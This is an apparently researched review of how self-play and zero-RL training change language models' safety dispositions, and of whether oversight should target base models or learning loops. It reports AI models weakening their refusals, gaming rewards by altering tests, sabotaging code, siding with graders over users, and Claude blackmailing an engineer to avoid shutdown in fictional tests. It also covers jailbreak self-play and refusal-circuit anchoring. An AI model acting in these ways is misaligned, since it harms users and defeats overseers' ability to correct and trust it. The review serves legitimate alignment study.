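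The reward-model results apply least, because neither R1-Zero nor Absolute Zero trained with a reward model that could pass on its preferences. Inherited preferences could matter in R1's later training, which did use reward models, and in any loop where a language model judges open-ended answers. R-Zero's majority vote could also pass on preferences, but mathematics questions rarely require value judgments such as choosing between freedom and love.

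The noun probabilities from pretrained models are more relevant. A zero-RL reasoner built on Llama would start with Llama's leaning towards agency words. Rewarding correct algebra wouldn't directly target that leaning, though it could shift it as a side effect.

Research on fine-tuning suggests that a zero-RL model may keep more of its base model's leanings than a chat model does. In Bhatia's experiments, SFT moved stances the most, and zero-RL skips SFT. In Liu's experiments, GRPO was worse than SFT at removing earlier preferences. But Liu applied GRPO after SFT on opinion data and rewarded particular opinions, so the setup had little in common with zero-RL apart from the algorithm.

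It is also unclear whether a base model has values to pass on. A value, as defined here, has to show up consistently across contexts, but a base model can continue a pacifist's speech and a general's equally well. If the persona theory is right, the base model passes on a range of characters and some tendency to choose certain ones.

Training on mathematics may do little to narrow that range. If honest and dishonest characters write correct proofs equally often, a correct proof doesn't make either character more likely. The prompt may narrow the range more, since R1-Zero's prompt casts the model as an assistant.

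Researchers could test this directly with Olmo 3's public checkpoints. They could run the 54 prompts on Olmo 3 and a second base model, before and after zero-RL, and check whether the difference between the two models remains after training. The noun-probability method suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow survey instructions. A trained reasoner normally writes out its working before answering, so researchers should measure the probabilities where it gives its final answer.

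### Do word rankings and survey answers predict conduct?

A model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" won't necessarily act differently from one with the opposite ranking. Christian and colleagues built their 54 prompts by rewording two questions, for example by replacing "greatest" with "best" or "ever" with "of all time". They found that the rankings persist across rewordings, which is much weaker than showing that a preference holds across contexts. In earlier work, they found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but giving such a short answer is still very different from making a decision.

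Testing reward models on realistic advice would be more informative. Researchers could write two equally helpful replies to someone deciding between a job abroad and staying near family, one favouring each choice. If Llama-based reward models consistently scored the reply favouring the job abroad higher than Gemma-based ones did, the word rankings would have predicted a difference that could affect users.

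A more basic weakness of survey answers is that they can depend on the order of the options. When Liu and colleagues reversed that order, the effect of the training data reversed in most cases, so that more Democratic examples made a model look more Republican. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to pick certain option numbers. Order also affected instruction-tuned models without this opinion training. With the options reversed, their choices differed from their choices under four other versions of the prompt 47% to 51% of the time. Changes in agreement scores also didn't track results on three established tests of social bias, so the scores are a poor guide even to other tests of attitudes.

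Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. The prompt flipped 33% of the answers that had matched the favoured group in Llama models that were neutral after the first stage of training. It flipped only 5% to 7% in those that had a clear preference after that stage, even if later training had changed the preference.

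Bhatia's measure is closer to behavior, because answering people's questions is much of what a chatbot does. A model that supports immigration in its answers may influence the people who read them. Predicting how the same model would sort visa applications requires a further inference.

The coin-flip test most clearly links a measured preference to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had already worked out which tasks Claude preferred, and those preferences predicted how it would continue a passage in the user's voice, a setting very unlike its later training. But the model was only writing about a task, and it gave up nothing by writing "heads". A stricter test for a reasoner would measure its preferences first and then give it problems in which acting on them lowers its reward.

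## What does the learning loop change without being asked to?

Absolute Zero rewards a model for setting and solving Python puzzles. The reward has nothing to do with harmful requests, yet models trained this way become more likely to answer them. A learning loop can have at least three kinds of side effect. It can erode a trait the base model had, amplify one the base model showed only sometimes, or produce a new trait from ideas the base model knew about but did not act on.

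### The "uh-oh moment"

Before proposing a puzzle at step 132 of the Absolute Zero run based on Llama-3.1-8B, the model wrote a plan for "an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep machine learning models guessing. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and say the Llama model occasionally produced worrying text.

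Much of the passage fits the proposer's job. The prompt requests a puzzle whose output is hard to predict, and the proposer earns more when the solver, which is itself an intelligent machine, usually fails. The low opinion of humans is harder to explain, because it is in neither the prompt nor the reward. But Llama's pretraining text presumably includes plenty of fiction about boastful machines, so the base model might have written the same line before any reinforcement learning.

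Each training step includes 192 proposals, so the run had produced about 25,000 by step 132. If untrained Llama wrote something this alarming once in 5,000 proposals, about five instances would have appeared by then even if training had no effect. We therefore can't tell from a single transcript whether training created the tendency. Researchers could find out by giving the untrained model the same 25,000 prompts and counting similar passages. Five from the base model and 15 from the trained one would be fairly good evidence that training had made them more common.

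The prompts would have to be the ones saved from the run, because many include earlier programs from the buffer. After the seed stage, the software leaves the comments in those programs, so a boastful comment in one puzzle could lead to another later without any change in the model's weights.

In *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter suggested that the self-play loop could do lasting harm if the proposer found puzzles that the solver fails because it is reluctant to help, perhaps because they involve hacking. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance, and the change might spread to other requests. The reward allows this because a refusal counts as a failed attempt. If the solver refuses a puzzle six times out of eight and solves it twice, the proposer receives 0.75, the same as for a puzzle that the solver attempts all eight times and solves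 twice. But this scenario is speculative, and typical Absolute Zero puzzles about lists and strings give a model little reason to refuse.

### Safety before and after self-play

Better evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' answers to harmful requests before and after training. The researchers tested four Absolute Zero models that Zhao's team had released, built on the plain and Coder versions of Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. The tests included HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. Without jailbreaks, all four models gave fewer safe answers than the models they started from.

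Shao and colleagues also trained the two 7-billion-parameter models themselves for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually. They note that safety can decline even when a model's self-made training data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

They describe this as damage to the models' "inherent safety alignment". But the starting models were base models, which had not been through a separate stage of safety training. Any reluctance the starting models had must have come from pretraining or mid-training, perhaps from chatbot answers in the training text. So the self-play loop seems to have weakened a reluctance that the models inherited from their bases.

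Part of the decline on HarmBench may come from the model becoming more competent. HarmBench counts any answer that isn't harmful as safe, so a base model that rambles in response to a request for bomb-making instructions gets the same mark as one that refuses. If self-play teaches the rambling model to stick to the task, its answers could become more harmful. But a separate test that asked the Coder models for 160 pieces of malicious code counted only clear refusals, and those also became less common.

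Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started instead from instruction-tuned models, which refused almost every harmful request. They trained three model families for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a GRPO-based method in which models improve at mathematics by training on their own output. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the results for EVOL-RL. Absolute Zero produced the same pattern.

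| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% | 29.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% | 24.1 |

Most of the fall in refusal rates came in the first 200 steps, after which they settled at around 70% to 75%. This plateau gives little support to Liu, Fu and Ho's expectation that longer training would cause further collapse. When they constrained a small set of internal features, refusals stayed above 95% and the models improved about as much as they did without the constraint, which counts against their suggestion of a fundamental tension between ability and safety.

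A model can also come to refuse less often without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised strategies from its past work and read them before starting a new task. After three rounds, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the researchers told the model to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the rate rose only to 66.9%.

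In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It abruptly began offering refunds to earn more high ratings. The base model's weights didn't change, so a developer could undo the new behavior by deleting the agent's memory. A change in the weights is harder to reverse without a saved checkpoint.

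### Is pressure to earn reward the cause?

Shao and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training a model to reach a goal may lead it to neglect safety limits. Optimising a reward can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates solutions, did more damage in one of their ablations. Fine-tuning on the same solutions left a safe rate of 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This fits Shenfeld's finding that supervised fine-tuning disturbs a model's other skills more than on-policy reinforcement learning does.

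One could broaden "pressure" to include any training on successful solutions. To test that version, researchers would need to train a model on its own harmless text with no measure of success. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*.

The experiment used two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that each model either refused or answered safely. In each round, each model acted as its own teacher. It answered a request with a short cue added, such as "Excellent", and was then trained to give the same token probabilities without the cue. The updated model became the teacher for the next round.

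The first answers were all safe, but the models gradually became unsafe, even though they had received no reward for completing a task. On a separate test of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. The cue "I like Owls" had similarly large effects, while "Do not help with my request" had no such effect. These figures are peaks, because the researchers chose the checkpoint from each run that scored as most misaligned on a smaller set of the questions.

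Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the models changed most in the first few tokens of their answers. They suspect that the cue makes a compliant opening slightly more likely and that each round builds on the last. If a model starts out complying 1% of the time and each round multiplies the odds of complying by 1.1, it will comply 1.1% of the time after one round, about 50% after 48 rounds, and about 99% after 96. Comparing the model before and after any single round would show little change.

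Training a model on its own output didn't cause misalignment when the researchers used randomly generated harmless prompts instead of harmful ones. They then searched for harmless prompts that would cause it, guided by answers from an already misaligned model. Training on those prompts raised compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Training on harmless-looking prompts can therefore weaken refusals, although prompts with this effect may rarely turn up unless someone searches for them.

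Absolute Zero doesn't use a cue or a teacher, so it must weaken refusals in some other way. It may also change how the model's responses begin. Only answers that attempt the task earn a reward, so training could make the model more likely to start working on any request, including harmful ones, because the same weights handle them all. Researchers could test this by tracking the probability that a response opens with a refusal during self-play, alongside the share of harmful answers.

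### Subliminal learning

A model's training data can also pass on traits that have no visible connection with its content. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In their experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

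The mathematics shows why a shared start might matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. Their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

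Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights or, if their outputs on the training data are identical, stays where it is. This holds whether the data is numbers, code or poems. If the two models had different starting weights, J would differ between them and the result would no longer follow. Even with shared starting weights, moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait.

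Later work has qualified the role of the shared base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned tens of thousands of students on number sequences from biased teachers and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. Most of the students were copies of a small set of 160-million-parameter base models.

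| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In their Pythia models, the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. For those models, much of the "hidden signal" seems to have been the teacher's slightly more frequent use of certain numbers.

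Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With a medium-sized adapter, the trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With the largest adapter, the figure was 10.3%, and in their tests the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also nearly vanished, at 12.9%, when they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples.

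But Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same for a stronger variant, in which researchers implant the trait by altering the teacher's internal activity. The effect evidently also occurs without LoRA, though it can depend heavily on the training settings and the prompt.

It is also unclear whether students acquire a preference or just a concept. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments on preferences have used teachers that like the thing in question. A student that mentions owls more often might have acquired the teacher's liking for them or only a tendency to mention them. The distinction matters a lot for values, because a model that has absorbed the concept of deception from its teacher may talk about it more without being any more deceptive.

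### Can a model pass traits to itself?

A self-taught reasoner trains on its own output, so it is both teacher and student. The two share a base, but the difference between them, Δ, is zero, so there is no hidden difference to pass on.

Sampling doesn't change this on average. Suppose a model writes answers and trains to imitate all of them, good and bad. The expected update is the average slope of log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y:

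Σ p(y) × slope of log p(y) = Σ slope of p(y) = slope of 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their total is zero. Single batches will still push the model in random directions, but not consistently toward its existing quirks.

A reward that favours some answers over others can also spread traits it doesn't target. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions have a boastful tone, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. If the model trains only on its correct solutions, the boastful share rises to 11.8% after one round and about 41% after ten. If both kinds of solution were equally accurate, the share would stay at 10% on average. The tone spreads because it is correlated with correctness, perhaps only because boastful solutions are also longer and more careful. This is ordinary selection, though it can look like subliminal learning because nobody rewarded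 boasting.

Subliminal learning becomes more plausible when developers use one trained model to teach a fresh copy of its own base model. DeepSeek did something like this when it fine-tuned R1 on rewritten samples from R1-Zero, since both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. A trait that R1-Zero picked up during reinforcement learning could in principle have passed to R1 through worked math problems. Rewriting the samples might not have prevented this, because other researchers have found subliminal transfer through paraphrased text.

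A language model that only grades another model's work can also pass on its traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad advice or similar material. A student from the same original model then wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the likelihood it assigned to each token in those answers. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it imitated the teacher's answers directly.

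A language model that acts as judge in the loop could pass its own traits on to the model being trained. The effect should be weaker when the judge gives one score per answer, because that conveys much less information than a score for every token. Absolute Zero avoids this route altogether because it checks answers with Python, which has no traits to pass on.

### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that the designers didn't intend. A model asked to fix a program might instead alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Fixing the program and altering the tests earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning strengthens whichever one the model succeeds with.

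In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code, though the training had rewarded none of these.

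When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Under the persona theory, this resembles the case of insecure code written on request, since an honest character might also cheat with permission. Suppose the deceitful character starts with a probability of 1%, and that when cheating is forbidden, an honest character cheats in 1% of tasks and a deceitful one in 50%. A single rewarded cheat then raises the probability of the deceitful character to about 34%. If cheating is allowed, and the honest character cheats in 90% of tasks and the deceitful one in 95%, that probability rises only to 1.1%.

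The reframed prompt may not remove the problem completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model could behave well in ordinary tests and badly when a prompt resembles its training tasks. If so, researchers should check whether reframing worked by testing the model on prompts like the original coding tasks as well as on general questions.

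Removing the cheating from the training data may not prevent misalignment either. Askin and colleagues cite evidence from production training that misalignment persisted downstream after developers filtered out episodes with reward hacking. They treat this as a case of subliminal learning, in which even a cheating model's honest solutions carry some of its traits.

Absolute Zero leaves less room for such cheating than most loops, because Python runs the answers and the solver can't edit the checks. The proposer has more freedom, because it earns reward when the solver struggles, whether a puzzle is deep or merely obscure. Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's programs were, on average, slightly more complicated than the solver's programs for the same function, and that the proposer often made code look more convoluted. They had prompted it for difficulty, so this is at most a mild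 form of gaming the reward.

### Seeking the reward itself

Beyond particular cheats, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, whatever the user asked for. On most tasks this looks like good work, because graders usually reward good work. Researchers can detect the difference only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

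All the versions had the same base model, so the increase must have come from the run itself. But pretraining had probably already taught the model what graders are and that test-takers try to please them. The result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit of pleasing graders or turned that knowledge into a new motive.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose a run has 1,000 successful updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader can each be reinforced 1,000 times. If they come equally from ten kinds of task, each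 specific trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the general strategy can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

On this account, Absolute Zero should favour reward-seeking less than the broad training that large companies use, because it has only three kinds of task and one checker. But this would not show that its models care about solving puzzles for their own sake. When Python checks the answer, being right and passing the check are the same thing, so training can't favour one motive over the other. If a developer later added tasks with a fallible grader, the two motives would produce different behaviour.

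### Erosion, amplification and new traits

These results fit three patterns, which researchers can distinguish, at least roughly, by comparing the base model with the trained one.

| Pattern | What the base model does | What the trained model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Shows the trait fairly often | Shows it less | Safe answers after Absolute Zero |
| Amplification | Already shows the trait | Shows it more | Qwen2.5-Math writing Python in its answers |
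| New trait from inherited concepts | Knows the idea but doesn't act on it | Acts on it | Sabotage after learning to hack rewards |

The same change can count as erosion or amplification, depending on what researchers measure. If refusals fall from 99% to 70%, compliance has risen from 1% to 30%. It is more useful to ask whether training actively strengthened compliance or only failed to maintain refusal, since the remedies may differ. Abdel Sadek's experiments suggest that training can strengthen compliance without rewarding it, by making a compliant opening a little more likely each round.

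It is harder to tell whether training amplified a behaviour or created it, because a behaviour too rare to show up in a test of the base model can still occur often enough in a long run for training to reinforce it. Finding no sabotage in a modest sample from the base model therefore doesn't show that the learning loop created the sabotage seen after training.

Changing the base model would be a stronger test. Researchers could train two base models on the same text, but with descriptions of sabotage removed for one of them, and then put both through the same learning loop. If only the model trained on those descriptions learned to sabotage, the trait would depend on an inherited concept, even if the base model had never acted on it.

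Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which each task had two coherent answers. The answers had no moral content, but the researchers arbitrarily labelled one of them misaligned. After ordinary alignment training, they fine-tuned the model to give the misaligned answer on one narrow set of prompts. For a hard task, the misaligned answers spread more widely when pretraining had included a larger share of them, despite the alignment training in between.

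## Should oversight target the base model or the learning loop?

Oversight means finding out how a model tends to behave and correcting it where necessary. A developer can concentrate on the base model, by choosing its training text and testing it before reinforcement learning begins, or on the learning loop, by adjusting the rewards, testing checkpoints and repairing any damage.

### The case for the base model

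Most of the reasoners in the experiments described so far were trained from a few Qwen and Llama base models, so many models could inherit a disposition from a single base. Zero-RL strengthens the case for overseeing the base model because it skips the supervised fine-tuning in which a developer would normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

Later training may also hide a disposition without removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite work by Ji and others in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards behaviour they had learned in pretraining. To find out how much pretraining text matters, they trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the text said about AI.

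One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on web text from which software had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. These synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

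The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but useful to an AI with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
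|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios is the most impressive result, since the model could not have learned those answers from matching documents. But the scenarios are multiple-choice questions, which measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. A model of this size can't carry out a long task in which it might deceive anyone.

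All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which left most of the difference in place. When the models were also instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

That may be partly because the later training's safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. The model trained on accounts of bad behaviour was the worst of the four before this training but better than the ordinary model afterwards, so a developer who ranked the base models by their first scores would have wrongly predicted the order of those two after training.

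### Safe text alone is not enough

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training text hardly ever described an AI facing such a decision. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for harmful requests. The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, trained them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems.

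| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational text about why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The full method also puts a warning tag in harmful passages during pretraining, so that software can later steer the model away from text likely to lead to the tag. The figure was 8.4% with tags added during pretraining and about 30% when the researchers added them only during fine-tuning.

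Before the mathematics training, all the models seemed about equally safe, and almost no attacks on them succeeded. The differences reappeared only when the models learned this unrelated skill, so a developer who tested a model just after safety training would have missed them.

For zero-RL, the more relevant comparison is between the base models before any fine-tuning, when 44% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary model and 11% against the one with safety pretraining. But Maini and colleagues taught mathematics by having the models imitate worked solutions, so their experiment doesn't show what survives reinforcement learning.

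### What survived reinforcement learning

Anthropic has investigated why, in fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that it had spread from training on other tasks, or that safety training had left a gap. They favour the third. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when it had to act by itself with tools, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.

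Two findings support them. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. And training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with the best mixture, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

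The researchers then put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution documents started out better than the baseline and stayed better, though the baseline also improved. This is the best evidence that the effect of changing a base model's training text can last through a learning loop.

However, the loop rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Absolute Zero rewards only correct answers and useful puzzles, so the documents' effect might not last as well under that training. The experiment also does little to rule out the second explanation for the blackmail, because training on code and mathematics might cause misbehaviour even if harmlessness training doesn't.

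Changing the base model's training text may reduce its abilities somewhat. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding the documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55%. They trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of these drops was due to chance.

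### The case for the learning loop

A model that passes every test before a learning loop can still fail afterwards. The instruction-tuned models that Liu, Fu and Ho trained with self-play lost about a quarter of their refusals in 500 steps. The refusal rate can fall further with more training, as it did for Gemma-2-2B, which refused 75.4% of requests after 500 steps and 61.2% after 5,000.

Some dispositions may not be measurable in a base model at all. The versions of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader all had the same base, which had not yet been trained with a grader. A test of that base could not have predicted how strongly each version would side with it.

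Tice and colleagues found that their pretraining documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating. A good base model helps most when later training leaves its dispositions unchanged, and rewarding cheating changes them.

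### How much can a KL penalty protect?

The simplest protection is a KL penalty, which Absolute Zero leaves out. Adding one is not a complete answer, as the formula for the penalised optimum shows. Suppose a model refuses a harmful training task 99% of the time, and a refusal earns 0 while an attempt earns 0.5 on average. For comparison, suppose the model answers a mathematics problem correctly 1% of the time, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

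| Penalty weight | Refusals of the harmful task at the optimum | Right answers to the mathematics problem at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | Almost none | Almost all |

In this example, a penalty strong enough to keep the refusals also prevents the model from learning much mathematics. A developer could avoid this with a weak penalty on mathematics and a strong one on a separate set of harmful requests. A loop like Absolute Zero's needs the separate set anyway, because a penalty usually covers only the training prompts, and Python puzzles contain few requests that a model should refuse.

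### Anchoring the refusal circuit

Liu, Fu and Ho apply a similar idea inside the network, in a method they call circuit anchoring. They use transcoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into many separate features. They look for the features that contribute most to a refusal, using 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections. These make up 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

To check that the features matter, the researchers switched them off and gave Llama 520 harmful requests from a fourth collection. Its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Scaling the same number of random features up or down had no consistent effect. So the chosen features affect refusals, though about half of the refusals must have depended on something else.

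During self-play, the method penalises changes in these features only. After 5,000 steps, the anchored Gemma model still refused 95.8% of harmful requests. It scored 45.4 on the ability tests, compared with 45.8 for the unanchored model. A more conventional remedy, rewarding the model for answers that a separate safety model approved, slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in ability.

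Anchoring can make a model too cautious. The paper reports a wrongful refusal rate below 18% on 1,000 ordinary requests, so the model could still have refused more than one harmless request in six. The rate rises sharply as the penalty gets stronger, and the paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another.

The method also requires a model that has transcoders and, more importantly, already refuses harmful requests. A zero-RL run starts from a base model that may refuse only some of them, and anchoring would at best preserve those refusals. It also would not directly address dishonesty or reward-seeking, which would require anchoring other circuits.

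### Safety as the game

Self-play can also improve safety if the game rewards it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle, and the defender answers. Other models judge whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Some of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

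The researchers prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least that. If some prompt still drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means only that the scoring model gives none of the defender's answers a negative score, and the researchers acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

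The method was tested on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It reduced successful attacks by up to 95% in models that had already been through safety training. Training on the game alone could make the models worse at ordinary conversation, so the method can optionally mix in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. It also uses a KL penalty.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar game in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* that stores the model's failures and returns to them later. Without a defence, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time. After training, none succeeded more than 3% of the time. Vicuna-7B, an older model, was harder to protect, with jailbreaks still succeeding up to 8.8% of the time. All 5,000 training goals were harmful, so this game, unlike the previous one, has no built-in penalty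 for refusing harmless requests.

These results suggest that self-play doesn't inevitably weaken safety, since its effect depends on what the game rewards. But both methods rely on another model as a judge, which may have inherited biases from its own base model. They also train the same weights to write jailbreaks and to resist them. Because this safety training is separate from a loop like Absolute Zero's, a developer would still need to test whether its benefits last when the model returns to such a loop.

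### Repairing the model afterwards

Intervening only after the loop has finished is the least disruptive approach, but it can work poorly. When Shao and colleagues used preference tuning to repair a model after self-training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Other repairs have worked much better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that each tried to fix one of ten known problems in models, such as deception or flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU to improve its scores on safety tests.

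The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and largely preserved general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat those that 28 experienced people, given up to eight hours each, devised for the same tests.

So the small improvement in Shao's experiment doesn't show that damage from self-training is irreparable, since a better method might have repaired much more. But developers can make these repairs only if they know what has gone wrong and can test for it, and a learning loop can change behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Anthropic also notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the improvements don't last, a developer who resumes the loop will have to repair the model again.

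### When the stages overlap

Developers increasingly use the same kinds of material in the base model's training and in the learning loop, which makes it harder to treat them as separate targets for oversight. Olmo 3 was trained on other models' reasoning during mid-training, before any reinforcement learning, and began to write "wait" at that stage. An overseer who looked only at the loop or only at the web text would have missed the source of the habit.

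A model can also acquire values late in training. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from their documents about well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning and preference optimisation, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training. Most of the benefit therefore came from a brief stage that a developer could call either the end of pretraining or the start of safety training.

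*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines all the training stages. It shows that some forms of reinforcement learning amount to pretraining on the model's own correct answers.

Let P be the total probability of a correct answer to a problem, and p(y) the probability of one particular correct answer y. If training tries to increase log P, the update follows

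slope of log P = Σ (p(y)/P) × slope of log p(y),

where the sum covers only correct answers. The fraction p(y)/P is the share of the model's correct answers that are y, so the right-hand side is an average over those answers. Each term is what pretraining would use if y were a piece of text to learn. With two correct answers out of eight attempts, each correct one gets a weight of 4 and the wrong ones get zero.

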